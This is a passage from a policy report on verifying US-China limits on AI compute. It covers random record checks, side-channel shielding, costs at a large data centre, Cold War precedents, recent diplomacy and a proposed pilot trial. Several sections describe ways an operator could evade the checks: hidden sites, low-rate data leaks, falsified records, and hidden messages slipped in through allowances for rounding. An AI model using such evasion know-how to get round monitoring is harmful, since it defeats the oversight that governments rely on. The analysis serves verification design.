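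However, governments are likely to worry about the amount of secret computing rather than its share of the total. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1 per cent of the work equals the output of 100 chips. If the country has ten such sites, the same amount is 0.01 per cent of the total, and the verifier needs about 32,000 checks for the same 96 per cent chance of catching it. Sampling still takes much less work than checking everything, but the number of checks needed grows with the country's computing if the parties want to catch violations of a fixed size.

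If the verifier spreads 3,200 checks evenly over a year, it has a 23 per cent chance of finding a false record in the first month and an 80 per cent chance within six months, by which time a secret training run might be finished. The verifier could instead do more checks at the start of the year, or whenever an operator installs many new chips.

One detection is enough to deter cheating if a single false record proves a violation and the penalty outweighs what the operator hoped to gain. The operator then has to get every false record past the verifier. A verifier that needs to know how much cheating occurred, perhaps to choose a proportionate response, must find many false records and therefore check far more records overall.

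Innocent faults weaken this kind of deterrence. Suppose hardware errors make one honest record in 1,000 fail its check. An honest operator would then have about three failures in 3,200 checks, and one that also falsified 0.1 per cent of its records would have about six. If the verifier accused an operator only after seven failures, it would wrongly accuse the honest one 4 per cent of the time and catch the cheater 46 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent if there were no hardware errors. The error rates are invented, but the example shows how much sampling depends on computations that repeat exactly.

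Sampling also takes storage, because the operator has to keep all the original data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the most storage that a site with 100,000 chips would need, assuming the site answers customers' requests at full speed and sends each token separately in a package of about 200 bytes. In a year, the verifier would accumulate 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The operator would accumulate 1,260 petabytes of traffic, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each.

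Cankaya and colleagues think compression and less wasteful packaging could cut these amounts by several orders of magnitude. Hashing 100 packets at a time would by itself reduce the verifier's share to 2 petabytes. However, checking a hash means repeating all the work it covers, so one hash a month would take up almost no space but require a month of computing to check. The parties would also have to agree on how long to keep the data, because each further year adds the same amount.

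### Whether a scheme can stay small

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that models trained at its limit of 10²⁴ operations will therefore become more capable over time, possibly much more. A fixed threshold gradually stops catching the models it was meant to catch. It also covers more sites over time, because faster and cheaper chips let more organisations do large training runs.

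Lowering the threshold preserves its original purpose but means the scheme must cover more sites. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to an eighth of that, and the number of chips needed to reach it in 90 days would drop from 12,860 to 1,600. After six years, 200 chips would be enough, even if chips had not improved. A scheme that began with a few very large sites would by then have to monitor ordinary server rooms.

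MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well. That would slow the decline of the threshold, but inspectors would then have to check what researchers are working on, which is more intrusive than checking buildings.

If governments only have to declare their largest training runs, as a warning to each other about their most advanced models, the threshold could rise with the frontier, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest declared run. The number of covered sites might then stay fairly stable. The threshold would have to be far enough below the largest run to catch a rival that had found a much more efficient method, and nobody could be sure how far that was. This approach would also do nothing about older capabilities that are already dangerous and become cheaper to develop every year, so it suits a transparency agreement better than a ban.

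Hidden sites are a problem even with a high threshold, because the sampling formula applies only to records that the verifier can draw from. The verifier cannot find a false record at a hidden site, however many records it examines elsewhere.

MIRI's draft would look for such sites by combining chip sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity monitoring, intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. The search covers the whole country, and how hard it is depends on the size of the smallest site that matters. At the 10²⁴ threshold, that site could be 129 chips in an office building.

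The IAEA's experience suggests that checking for undeclared activity would be the slowest part of AI verification. By 2025, 138 states had full safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. It was still assessing the other 63 for undeclared material or activity, which does not mean it suspected them of cheating. Access can also shrink after a state has granted it. The European Union said in June 2026 that the IAEA had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, and blamed Iran's lack of cooperation.

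## What verification costs and who bears it

A scheme that covers more sites needs more equipment, guards and inspectors. Designers who have priced the equipment expect it to cost far less than the chips it monitors, but most of their figures cover only parts. A government or company may lose more through staff costs, slower computing and delay.

### Prices for parts

Little money has gone into development so far. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024. They expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for security features in chips, some of it for purposes other than verification. A demonstration gateway is affordable at that level of funding, since it would take a few months' pay for a small team of engineers. But the device would also have to withstand attacks by experts as good as a rival's. Because such experts have little time to spare,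 Baker and colleagues suggest running pilots before bringing them in, perhaps from intelligence agencies, and starting to manufacture only after that. The gateway estimate does not include the cost of testing at that level.

The gateway's parts appear cheap. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips would send out at most about 320 gigabits per second. A single reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 has enough circuits to hash all of that. Storing a year of traffic would take 45,000 hard drives, which would cost €22.5 million at €500 each, or less than 1 per cent of the price of the site. This estimate deliberately overstates the traffic, but it leaves out the machines that hold the drives, and a second year of records would cost as much again.

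The cost of sealing the building is less certain. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates the cost of the parts needed to stop an operator from signalling to its chips by radio, sound, power cable or cooling water. Each group of eight server racks would stand in a sheet-metal enclosure with radio jammers, sensors and filters on the power cables. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' $32 million price. The steel would cost only a few hundred dollars, and the filters are probably the most expensive item. Manufacturers mostly make the filters to order by hand, so the lower estimate depends on mass production.

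The estimate is this low partly because the design tolerates leaks of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, an operator would need more than three years to send out a model with 70 billion weights, but could send out 54 megabytes of a secret model's answers every day. Preventing leaks of answers too would require stronger shielding or other checks, which would cost more.

If several groups of racks train a model together, each would also need hundreds of transceivers under the verifier's control. MIRI expects the transceivers to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of the servers.

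These are all engineering estimates. The shielding figures come from a three-week study, and the gateway figures come from a design that nobody has built in full. Cankaya's limits of 10 per cent, and ideally 1 per cent, of the cost of the monitored hardware are assertions unsupported by any survey or precedent.

### One large data centre

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size and cost of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* put the cost of that Indiana site at about $39.3 billion in October 2026. One per cent of this is $393 million, and 10 per cent is $3.93 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. If the cost estimate were off by the same factor, the true cost could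 be as low as $28 billion or as high as $55 billion.

Cankaya's percentages apply only to the monitored hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) attributes $30 billion of a typical $44 billion cost to computing hardware, and the rest to buildings, electrical equipment, land and other items. At that ratio, New Carlisle holds about $26.8 billion of hardware, so verification equipment would cost $268 million at 1 per cent of the hardware's value and $2.7 billion at 10 per cent.

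Treaty bodies have yearly budgets, so a fair comparison needs a yearly figure. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers cost their owner about 24 per cent of the purchase price each year, including financing. If verification equipment lasts as long as servers, it would cost $64 million a year at 1 per cent and $643 million at 10 per cent.

The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* gives an operational regular budget of €436.1 million, or about $500 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. Safeguards receive only part of this, because nuclear verification is one of the major programmes in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. Even if the whole budget went to the nearly 3,000 safeguards visits the agency made in 2025, each visit would cost only about €145,000.

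The table compares this budget with possible yearly costs at New Carlisle. The guard figure is based on invented numbers: one post at each of the site's 18 buildings, five people to staff each post around the clock, and $150,000 a year per person.

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | $14 million | Invented staffing and pay |
| Use of the whole site for one day to repeat part of a training run | $24 million | Epoch AI's cost model |
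| Equipment at 1 per cent of hardware | $64 million | Cankaya's preferred limit |
| Computing that runs 1 per cent slower | $88 million | Epoch AI's cost model |
| *The IAEA's whole operational regular budget* | *about $500 million* | *Published budget* |
| Equipment at 10 per cent of hardware | $643 million | Cankaya's upper limit |
| Replacing servers after only three years | $4.7 billion | Epoch AI's cost model |

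The whole site costs about $8.8 billion a year to own and run, so a scheme that slowed every chip by 1 per cent would cost the operator more than the equipment would at Cankaya's preferred price. Telemetry and the gateway should avoid most of this loss because neither slows the chips. The random checks may cost more because they need computing that repeats exactly, and operators other than DeepSeek would have to adapt their own systems to provide it.

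Installation could also be costly. If fitting the equipment shut New Carlisle for two weeks, the operator would lose about $340 million, more than the equipment would cost at 1 per cent. An operator could avoid much of that loss by fitting one building at a time or adding the equipment during construction.

Guards would cost more, proportionately, at small sites. At New Carlisle, the guards in the table would add 0.2 per cent to the yearly cost of the hardware. At a site with 5,000 chips at $30,000 each, the hardware costs $36 million a year, and two guard posts would add 4 per cent. A low threshold would therefore make a scheme more expensive per chip as well as larger.

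Inspectors might also want to take some servers apart to look for hidden devices. MIRI warns that dismantling or destroying ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time, or $40 million at its price of $4 million a rack. If one rack in 100 contained a hidden device that inspectors would recognise, a random sample of ten would include such a rack only 10 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, they would have to open about 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion. That is more than 4 per cent of the hardware at a site the size of New Carlisle, so repeated teardowns could cost far more than all the shielding.

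The two governments might also refuse to check records on ordinary computers and want a separate cluster that both helped build. A cluster with 1 per cent of New Carlisle's capacity would cost roughly $390 million, including its buildings. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the mechanisms that need substantial work well before anyone can use them.

### Whether expense has stopped an agreement

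Governments have complained about the expense of verification, but in the cases described earlier, expense either changed the scheme or had little effect on the outcome. Cost may be one reason New START had no resident inspectors, but the treaty kept regular visits. The IAEA concentrated nuclear safeguards on a few strategic points because industrial states worried about the burden. Cost was still in dispute when the Trilateral Initiative ended, but by then both governments had lost interest in its purpose.

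When governments refused inspections outright, as Moscow did in 1963 and 2022 and Washington did over biological weapons in 2001, they cited security, business secrecy or politics rather than expense. This fits Coe and Vaynman's untested assumption that inspectors cost little compared with an arms race.

Money matters more once an agreement is in force, because it limits how much inspectors can check. The EU told the IAEA that safeguards will probably need more funding, because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities they cover keep growing.

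These cases are only partly reassuring about AI, because negotiators may have dropped very expensive ideas before anyone could formally reject them, and AI verification equipment could cost far more than past inspections. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity, which at $30 billion a gigawatt means about $470 billion of hardware. If verification equipment cost 1 per cent of that, the total would be $4.7 billion, or about $1.1 billion a year. At 10 per cent, it would be $47 billion, or about $11 billion a year. The lower figure is probably tolerable for companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, but the higher one could well determine whether states adopt a scheme.

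### Who pays

Existing agreements divide verification costs differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member with chemical weapons to pay for inspectors to verify the weapons' storage and destruction, unless the convention's executive council decides otherwise. Under the standard safeguards agreement in INFCIRC 153, the state and the IAEA each pay their own expenses, but the IAEA reimburses extraordinary costs that result from its requests if it agreed to in advance.

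Who pays for verification affects how the verifier behaves. If the host pays for everything, the verifier has no financial reason to limit its demands. If the verifier had to pay $4 million for each rack it destroyed, it would choose racks carefully. However, a verifier short of money might check too little. An agreement could make the host pay for guards and routine equipment, and the verifier pay for its own devices and anything its inspectors break.

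Verification costs would fall unevenly on the United States and China whether the host country or the verifying country paid. Most of the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks are American, although its coverage of other countries is less complete. The United States would therefore probably bear most of the cost if the host paid, and China would if the verifier paid, because it would have more foreign sites to check.

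A common fund avoids some of this bargaining but depends on members paying on time. The EU complained that €124.2 million of contributions to the IAEA's regular budget, nearly a third of the total due for 2025, was still unpaid. The IAEA has many members to fall back on, but in a fund with only two, either government could weaken the inspections by withholding its share.

Companies would bear much of the burden of verification. A government might gladly pay 1 per cent more for computing if this restrained its rival, but the company that owns the data centre receives only a small part of that benefit. It would lose computing time and risk exposing its trade secrets, and the agreement might also limit what it can sell. It would object more strongly if competitors in countries outside the agreement did not face the same burdens. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them,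 so Amazon might pay for the verification equipment while Anthropic worried about its models.

A company that dislikes the rule itself may also find it easier to complain about the price. If a government paid for the equipment, it would find out whether price was the real objection. Governments already give data centres large subsidies, and Epoch AI notes that most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A 6 per cent tax on New Carlisle's hardware would come to $1.6 billion, six times the cost of verification equipment if that equipment cost 1 per cent as much as the hardware. A state could grant the exemption only to companies that accept verification equipment. However, no subsidy would compensate a company for losing a valuable model to a rival, so it would still want proof that the scheme was secure.

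### Retrofit or better chips

Building verification into new chips could eventually be cheaper than adding it to old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security circuits on each chip to meter its use. Together they would need at most 400 million transistors, 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. A data centre with such chips might need fewer taps and visits, and its owner could install the new chips when the old ones were due for replacement. The expense of new hardware comes from replacing old chips early, as the last row of the table shows.

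Waiting also looks attractive because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle's computing capacity to more than double by early 2028, when today's chips would provide only 47 per cent of it. If secure chips were ready now, they could provide the rest without anyone replacing existing chips early.

Chips designed for verification are not ready, and estimates of the delay vary widely. Scher and Thiergart expect new chips with stronger security to take two to five years, including the time to replace existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a longer estimate of five and a half to eight years for chips that meter their own use: 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough of them are in use. Both estimates are researchers' judgements, and they seem to differ mostly in how long they assume old chips will stay in service.

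Retrofits should be quicker, though some would still take years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. Cankaya's design goal is taps that the parties could deploy within weeks or months. Harack and colleagues' figure of several months for equipment outside the chips is a best case.

A delay of a few years could matter more than an added cost of a few per cent. The computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If this continued through a four-year delay, the largest training runs would use 256 times as much computing as they do now, and an agreement meant to give early warning of such runs would come too late for models trained in the meantime. Political interest may also fade in that time,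 as it did during the Trilateral Initiative.

The acceptance sum can be used to roughly compare delay with price. Filtered monitoring cost 1, and its benefits exceeded its other burdens by 3.4. If those benefits and burdens were spread evenly over ten years, a three-year delay would lose 1.02 of that surplus, slightly more than the scheme's entire cost. With these invented numbers, a government would do better to pay twice as much for equipment available now than to wait more than three years for the cheaper version.

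Old chips are another reason to retrofit. If a country had a million insecure chips today and kept them running, it could still use them for a secret training run in 2030, even if they had become a tiny share of its computing power. The parties to an agreement that relied on secure chips would have to monitor the old ones in some other way or pay to scrap them.

The case for waiting for secure chips is strongest if retrofits fail their tests or a government refuses to let foreign guards and inspectors into its data centres. Secure chips might reduce the number of guards and inspectors needed, but both governments would have to accept the same chip design or check each other's. Development also has to start early, because it is easier to require new features in all advanced chips while only a few companies can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this period may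 last no longer than it takes to develop secure chips.

The two governments could therefore begin with taps and guards at the largest sites while they fund work on better chips. They would pay for two systems, but research costs little compared with the hardware. Baker and colleagues' highest total for 2024 and 2025 combined is $14.1 million, about 5 per cent of what verification equipment would cost at New Carlisle at the 1 per cent rate.

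## How states could begin, and what the United States and China have accepted so far

Governments can test verification equipment together before they agree on the limits it would verify. During the Cold War, scientists from many countries spent two decades learning to pool earthquake recordings to recognise a secret nuclear test. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory.

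### Two decades of shared seismology

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to work out how countries could combine their seismic records to detect underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 treaty had left legal. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They did not have to decide whether the system would be good enough for a treaty, so they could keep working after the political talks on a complete ban broke down in 1980.

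The group ran three large trials. In 1984, stations in 37 countries mainly exchanged summary figures, such as the time and strength of each tremor. In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, which Soviet officials had resisted sharing until the mid-1980s. The recordings let others repeat the analysis. Centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra analysed the same data separately and then had to reconcile their results, which was laborious. For the third trial, which began in January 1995, the group sent all the data to a single centre near Washington.

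Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994, and states started signing it in September 1996. The third trial was the starting point for the treaty's monitoring network, so negotiators did not have to invent one in under three years. But the scientists did not cause the negotiations, which began only after the Cold War ended. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

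Participating countries revealed little, because each ran its own stations and the instruments recorded only ground movement. AI development produces no signal that is as harmless to share. The closest may be the power readings described earlier, but even those reveal when a laboratory is busy.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 concerned a narrower dispute over how to measure the size of underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting these tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. The Reagan administration argued that distant seismometers could misjudge the size of a Soviet test by a factor of two, so a test that looked like 150 kilotons might have been 300.

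American officials wanted to measure explosions from close by, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, faster if the explosion is larger, and electrical pulses sent down the cable show how quickly it is getting shorter. Soviet officials preferred seismology, which did not require foreigners at the test site.

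The two governments agreed to try both methods. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The host took its own measurements each time, so both sides could compare the results. Each government also gave the other the sizes of five of its earlier tests, which helped seismologists calibrate their distant instruments.

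A cable that close to a bomb could also pick up signals that reveal how the bomb works. The verification protocol that the two presidents signed in June 1990 therefore let the host fit devices that blocked signals unrelated to the size of the explosion. It also let the host examine duplicate sets of the visitors' equipment. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 that September, and it came into force in December, 16 years after it was signed.

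The experiment clearly helped, but it took place after Gorbachev had accepted inspectors for missiles, when relations were improving quickly. Many seismologists also thought distant instruments were already accurate enough. If they were right, the experiment removed a political objection more than a technical one, which would fit Van Der Vink and Paine's account of these talks. It could remove that objection because it tested the method the American objectors had demanded. A trial of AI verification would persuade more officials if the sceptics on each side helped to choose what it tested.

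### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed on principles and on ways to talk. Unofficial meetings came first. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held a dialogue since 2019. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit this dialogue with helping to prepare a meeting between the two governments in Geneva in May 2024.

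In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (American statement, quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Their affirmation included no verification measures. Checking it would require access to nuclear command systems, which are among each state's most closely guarded secrets.

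The Beijing summit of May 2026 mainly produced a general framework for relations, which Xi calls "constructive strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May and September summits together produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, but does not mention verification.

The more specific steps came in September. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Four days later, at the White House, Xi told President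 Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account.

The American statement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence") and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Lonergan points out that these measures have no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

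Trump explained the limits by telling reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is the position of a state that expects to win, and even a verification scheme that worked perfectly may be worth little to such a state.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging test methods would give both governments a common vocabulary, but it would not show either government whether the other had used the methods.

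Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details on what these would be or how they would apply. According to HuffPost Greece, Trump also told NBC that the two leaders had not gone into definitions.

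Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor KJZZ's account of Trump's trip mentions a session of the dialogue promised for November.

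None of these steps gives either government access to the other's data centres. They are weak evidence of what the two would refuse, though, because neither government's statements mention a request for such access. The principles are also easy to endorse, because a government can promise to keep humans in command of its weapons without changing its plans, especially if each side may decide for itself what human command means.

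Even the incident channel needs information that the governments may not have. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has broad authority over its companies but divides responsibility among several agencies. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. If China reported nothing for a year, the United States could not tell whether there had been no incidents, a company had failed to report one, or the Chinese government had chosen not to share it.

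### What experts propose

Researchers in both countries have gone further than their governments. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes rules for military AI that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed ahead of the September summit. Sisson would require a human decision before any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries use the term for the same practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. In the same article, Carla Freeman, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, warns that Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military hotline during the spy-balloon incident of 2023.

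The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. The paper, by 12 Chinese and Western authors, considers how governments could turn a broad aim, such as preventing the misuse of AI, into a specific claim that someone can check.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, inspections and audits would belong to the first group, mathematical proofs and signed statements from chips to the second, and network taps and power sensors to the third. They present the approaches as complementary, but say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

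Shih and colleagues want both countries to trust the research as well as the finished equipment. This would address a weakness of flexHEGs (the added guarantee chips), which is that China might first encounter them as a tool of American export controls. After the dispute over Nvidia's H20, Beijing would have good reason to doubt a device it had no part in designing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also considers verification research a suitable area for rivals to work on together, based on how much cooperation might reveal sensitive information or advance dangerous capabilities.

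Some Chinese interest in technical checks is public. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's security centre, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without exposing the model's weights. That is true of small computations, but proving all the work of a large site would take far too much computing, as the figures for zkLLM showed.

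The proposals differ greatly in ambition. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead forecasts that one to two years of work will produce several loosely connected arrangements, including technical channels between expert bodies. It warns that no Chinese agency has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. An American team arriving for a joint experiment might not know which Chinese agency could approve it.

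### The first pilots

Two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, are building equipment that such an experiment could use. Amodo describes what both are building in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, where it also argues for more work in their field, so the account is not independent.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeating some of the recorded work, much as Cankaya's design would. It compares the results using DiFR, which runs the model again with the same random choices and allows for small rounding differences. The comparison could show whether the rack was using the model its operator had declared, but the allowance for rounding differences leaves room for the hidden messages described earlier.

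Lucid runs a test site inside a research cluster, where it has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, a group whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This addresses a common weakness of such experiments, that the same researchers often design both the defence and the attack. But the red team lacks the resources of a hostile intelligence service, and Amodo's article reports no results from either pilot.

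The companies also have no customer to tell them which claims to verify, so engineers have to guess until a government chooses one. Amodo gives three examples of such claims: that certain chips only run finished models, that a site uses a model which has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. It asks companies and governments which claims matter most. According to the article, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

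### A first scheme

A joint trial between the United States and China could borrow the main idea of the 1988 experiment by letting each side measure something whose true value the host knows. The terms below are one possible version.

| Term | What the two governments would agree |
|---|---|
| Site | One hall in each country, with 256 Nvidia H200 chips and no other work in the building |
| Claim | The hall only answers requests, using one openly published model |
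| Access | The same number of engineers, visits and instruments on each side |
| Equipment | Optical splitters that both sides examine, and each side's own processors, with spare copies for the other to take apart |
| End date | After 90 days, when each side removes what it brought |

Both halls would use H200s because a verifier can repeat a computation more exactly on the same kind of chip. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, according to Bessent's remarks in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Beijing might prefer Chinese chips, but the H200s would only be tested, and neither side would rely on them to judge the other.

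On 20 of the 90 days, the host would deliberately break the rule by running hidden training. It would choose the days at random, add random text to the list so that nobody could guess the contents, and give the verifier a hash of the result at the start. Each day the verifier would record whether it thought the host had kept the rule. At the end the host would reveal the list, and the verifier could use the hash to confirm that the list had not changed.

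Suppose the verifier catches all 20 violations. A method that caught only 86 per cent of violations would do this 5 per cent of the time, so both governments could be fairly confident that the true detection rate was higher. If there were also no false alarms on the 70 honest days, the same reasoning would put the false-alarm rate below about 4 per cent a day. In a scheme with 50 such halls, that could still mean up to two false alarms a day on average. A longer trial could narrow these ranges.

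The trial should also test whether the equipment protects secret data. The host could put a file of random numbers among the data the equipment is supposed to protect, and the verifier's engineers would try to extract it. If they succeeded, both sides would learn of a serious flaw without exposing a real secret. Norway and Britain used cobalt in place of weapons material for much the same reason.

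**Intrusiveness.** Foreign engineers would enter the building often for a site of its size. They would learn little, because the model is public, the requests could be invented for the trial, and nothing else happens there. A government that fears any foreign visitor would still object, but it could put the building far from anything sensitive.

In the trial, each side would rely on its own processors and on optical parts that it could examine. Because no real secrets would be involved, the verifier could take its equipment home afterwards and check it for tampering, which the host of a real warhead inspection might never allow. The trial would not show whether either side could trust the same equipment at a site that holds valuable models.

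If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, one hall could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is too little for a frontier training run, so neither country would have to worry much about what the other's hall could do. For the same reason, the result would provide almost no evidence about compliance across a country.

Monitoring 256 chips for 90 days would cost each government about $5.5 million, besides the chips. Most of that would go to engineers, assuming each government paid 20 of them $250,000 each for a year's work. Two guard posts, staffed at the rates assumed for New Carlisle, would cost about $370,000. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the chips would fill eight racks, the number in each of MIRI's shielded enclosures, and the shielding would cost up to $150,000. The total is more than 70 per cent of the price of the chips at $30,000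 each, far above Cankaya's 10 per cent limit. But that limit is meant for equipment in regular use, and most of this money would pay for learning how to build the equipment. The larger difficulty may be finding an agency to pay. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American body for testing AI at $15 million.

The acceptance sum gives a rough estimate of the trial's value. In the earlier example, filtered monitoring scored 2.4 with sound equipment and −1.6 with a 20 per cent chance of compromise. A government that considered the two cases equally likely would expect 0.4 from adopting the scheme untested. If it could learn from a trial which case was true, it would adopt the scheme only in the good case and expect 1.2. The trial is then worth up to 0.8, so it is worthwhile if its exposure and cost total less than that, compared with 4 for the full scheme.

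A real trial would tell them less, because either government might hold back its best methods. A host that hoped to cheat later would choose disguises it knew the equipment could catch, and a verifier that planned to spy would not reveal its best way of extracting data. Each side could reduce this problem by letting an independent red team run some of the attacks. Failing the trial would still be strong evidence against the equipment, but passing would only justify harder tests.

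### The case against starting small

A successful trial could give politicians false confidence. They might say the two countries can now verify AI, when the trial covered only 256 chips in a hall that the host picked. A cheating government would be glad to take part, since it would lose nothing and its rival might then watch other sites less closely.

Weak rules can also last a long time. Once the 1963 treaty had ended most of the fallout from tests, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban, and states did not sign one for another 33 years. Eleven states still use the IAEA's flawed original agreement for small users. An AI agreement limited to a few volunteered sites might last too, with officials on both sides defending it because it was the only one they had.

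Delay is a more pressing danger for AI than it was for nuclear tests. The Group of Scientific Experts could take 20 years because the physics of an underground explosion did not change. At the rate of growth given earlier, training runs would become 16 times as large during a two-year programme of preparation and testing. A government that wanted no limits could also point to the trial whenever anyone asked it to do more.

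These objections are serious, but they apply more strongly to a small permanent agreement than to a short trial. A fixed end date would require the two governments to decide openly whether to stop, repeat the trial or extend it to a working site. They could agree beforehand to publish what the trial had not covered, starting with hidden data centres. The trial would not certify compliance with a treaty, so neither side would have grounds to relax its intelligence work.

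The comparison with 1963 also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Khrushchev had already refused all inspections when the final talks opened, so holding out for a complete ban might have produced no treaty at all. As of November 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to any verification, and refusing to start small would probably have left them without any. The risk of delay is harder to answer. The best protection is to design the larger scheme while the trial is running, just as Washington had outlined missile inspections before Moscow would accept them.

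Even good results may not bring an agreement. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports no clear consensus on how much tested, ready equipment would change governments' decisions. The Cold War record leaves the same doubt. The 1988 experiment settled an objection within two years because both leaders by then wanted the treaty, but the seismologists had to wait until after the Cold War for governments willing to use their work.
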